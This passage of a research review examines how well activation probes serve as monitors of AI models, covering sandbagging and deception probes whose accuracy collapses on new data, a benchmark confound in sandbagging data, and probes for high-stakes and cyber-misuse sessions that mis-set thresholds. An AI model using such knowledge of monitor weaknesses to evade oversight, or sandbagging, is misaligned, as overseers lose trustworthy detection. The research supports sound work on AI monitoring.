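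In September, the same researcher tested whether averaging activations contributed to the reversal, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 912 sandbagging responses. Each response was tested in its original form and as a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer. One probe averaged activations over the whole response and another over its last four tokens. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
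|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same rewriting raised the AUROC with one averaging rule and lowered it with the other. On the original responses, one rule gave a reversed ranking and the other gave a ranking slightly better than chance. A report that gives a probe's layer and AUROC but not its averaging rule therefore omits a choice that can change the conclusion. The experiment does not show that averaging caused the original reversal, and neither rule produced a usable probe.

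The follow-up also found a flaw in the sandbagging data. Most of the deceptive answers were to questions from one benchmark and most of the honest answers were to questions from another, so predicting deception from the benchmark alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could do very well on this dataset by recognizing the type of question. This may partly explain why probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 in August, even with the smallest model.

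### Finding the components that transfer

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the activations it reads may still contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on the roleplaying data with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their basic probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. The AUROC was 0.157 in the August replication, which used the same model and datasets but an earlier layer and differently prepared activations. Yoo and Skapars used the layer whose probes had transferred best in previous work, so 0.606 may be a somewhat favourable starting point.

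They then broke the activations down into principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most, and searched the top 100 for a small set that worked on the new data. The search used labels from the new dataset to choose components, but the probe's weights still came only from roleplaying. With an average of 14 components, the AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832. On one of two insider-trading tests, 15 components raised it from 0.706 to 0.929. These results nearly matched those of probes trained directly on the new datasets.

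The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of activations. The probe had apparently relied on features specific to roleplaying even though more general ones were available.

A developer without labels from the new dataset has to find those components some other way. Yoo and Skapars had a language model examine the training examples at both extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast between them would apply to other data. On the insider-trading test, a probe using the 19 best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the basic probe and the label-guided one. The gain was smallest on sandbagging, where the data had changed most. There the probe closed only 25% of the gap and had an AUROC of 0.662.

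### Why probes for high-stakes conversations transfer better

Other probes have kept much of their accuracy on new data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training data. On six other datasets, most of them written by people, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

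The researchers had tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. Their first synthetic examples depended too much on particular words, so they varied the situations, tone and style, and filtered out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. Some shortcuts remained. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but its classification changed when they removed the word "emergency".

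A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the thresholds a monitor would need. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model classifier. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's alarms at that threshold would be correct. If only one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

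The test sets were also easier than real traffic because McKenzie and colleagues left out conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or could not label confidently. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probe significantly, which suggests that a small sample of real traffic is worth labelling even when synthetic data is plentiful.

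The property being detected may explain much of the difference between these probes and the deception probes. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each property had four to six kinds of conversation. The table shows the median AUROC when a probe was trained on one kind and tested on the others.

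| Property | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within a single kind of conversation, all three properties were about equally easy to learn. With synthetic data, 7 to 11 examples of that kind were typically enough for half of the possible improvement. The properties differed in how much examples of one kind of conversation helped with another kind. A new dataset of high-stakes conversations may therefore be less of a change for a probe than a new dataset about following instructions. Checkervarty did not test deception, but deception resembles instruction-following in that the label depends on how a reply relates to something else, such as what the model knows.

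The test sets for harmful replies and instruction-following also guard against the flaw in the sandbagging data. Nearly all of them pair a positive and a negative reply to the same prompt, so a probe that recognizes only the topic does no better than chance. Before seeing any real traffic, a developer can run the transfer test on synthetic data to judge how many kinds of conversation the training data needs to cover.

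### From simulated tools to real use

A monitor for AI agents has to work on long sessions in which the agent runs commands and reads the results. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for such sessions on over a million labelled segments, each containing a single request, action or explanation. Much of the data came from a synthetic campaign in which one AI system tried to get another to do something harmful. In some sessions the agent's commands really ran, and in others a language model made up the results.

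Training probes on simulated tool results barely lowered their performance. Performance here is the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On sessions with real tools, a probe trained on simulated tools scored 0.892 and one trained on real tools scored 0.903, a difference that could be due to chance. On sessions with simulated tools, the two probes scored practically the same.

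The source of the conversations mattered much more, as the next table shows. The two training sets were similar in size. The mixed one combined conversations from the campaign with sessions from deployment and outside vendors.

| Training data | Score on campaign sessions | Score on deployment and vendor sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed | 0.930 | 0.836 |

An evaluator with only campaign sessions would have slightly preferred the campaign-only probe, even though it did far worse than the mixed probe on the other sessions. The mixed probe was tested on sessions from the same sources as its training data, so its advantage may be smaller on sources that neither training set included.

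Thresholds did not carry over reliably between datasets either. Alfano and colleagues set the final probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.6% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, 2.5% in the synthetic campaign, 6.9% in the deployment data and about 19% (with a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points) in one vendor's data. A developer who needs a particular false positive rate has to check it on the traffic the probe will monitor.

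Whether the probe beat the language model classifiers also depended on the test. On segments of agent sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful ones, while the best of three classifiers caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage there because the same labelling process produced its training labels and the test labels. On single requests from a separate cybersecurity benchmark, all three classifiers did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

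Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores as a training signal, but it is still unclear whether a probe would stay accurate if developers trained a model against it.
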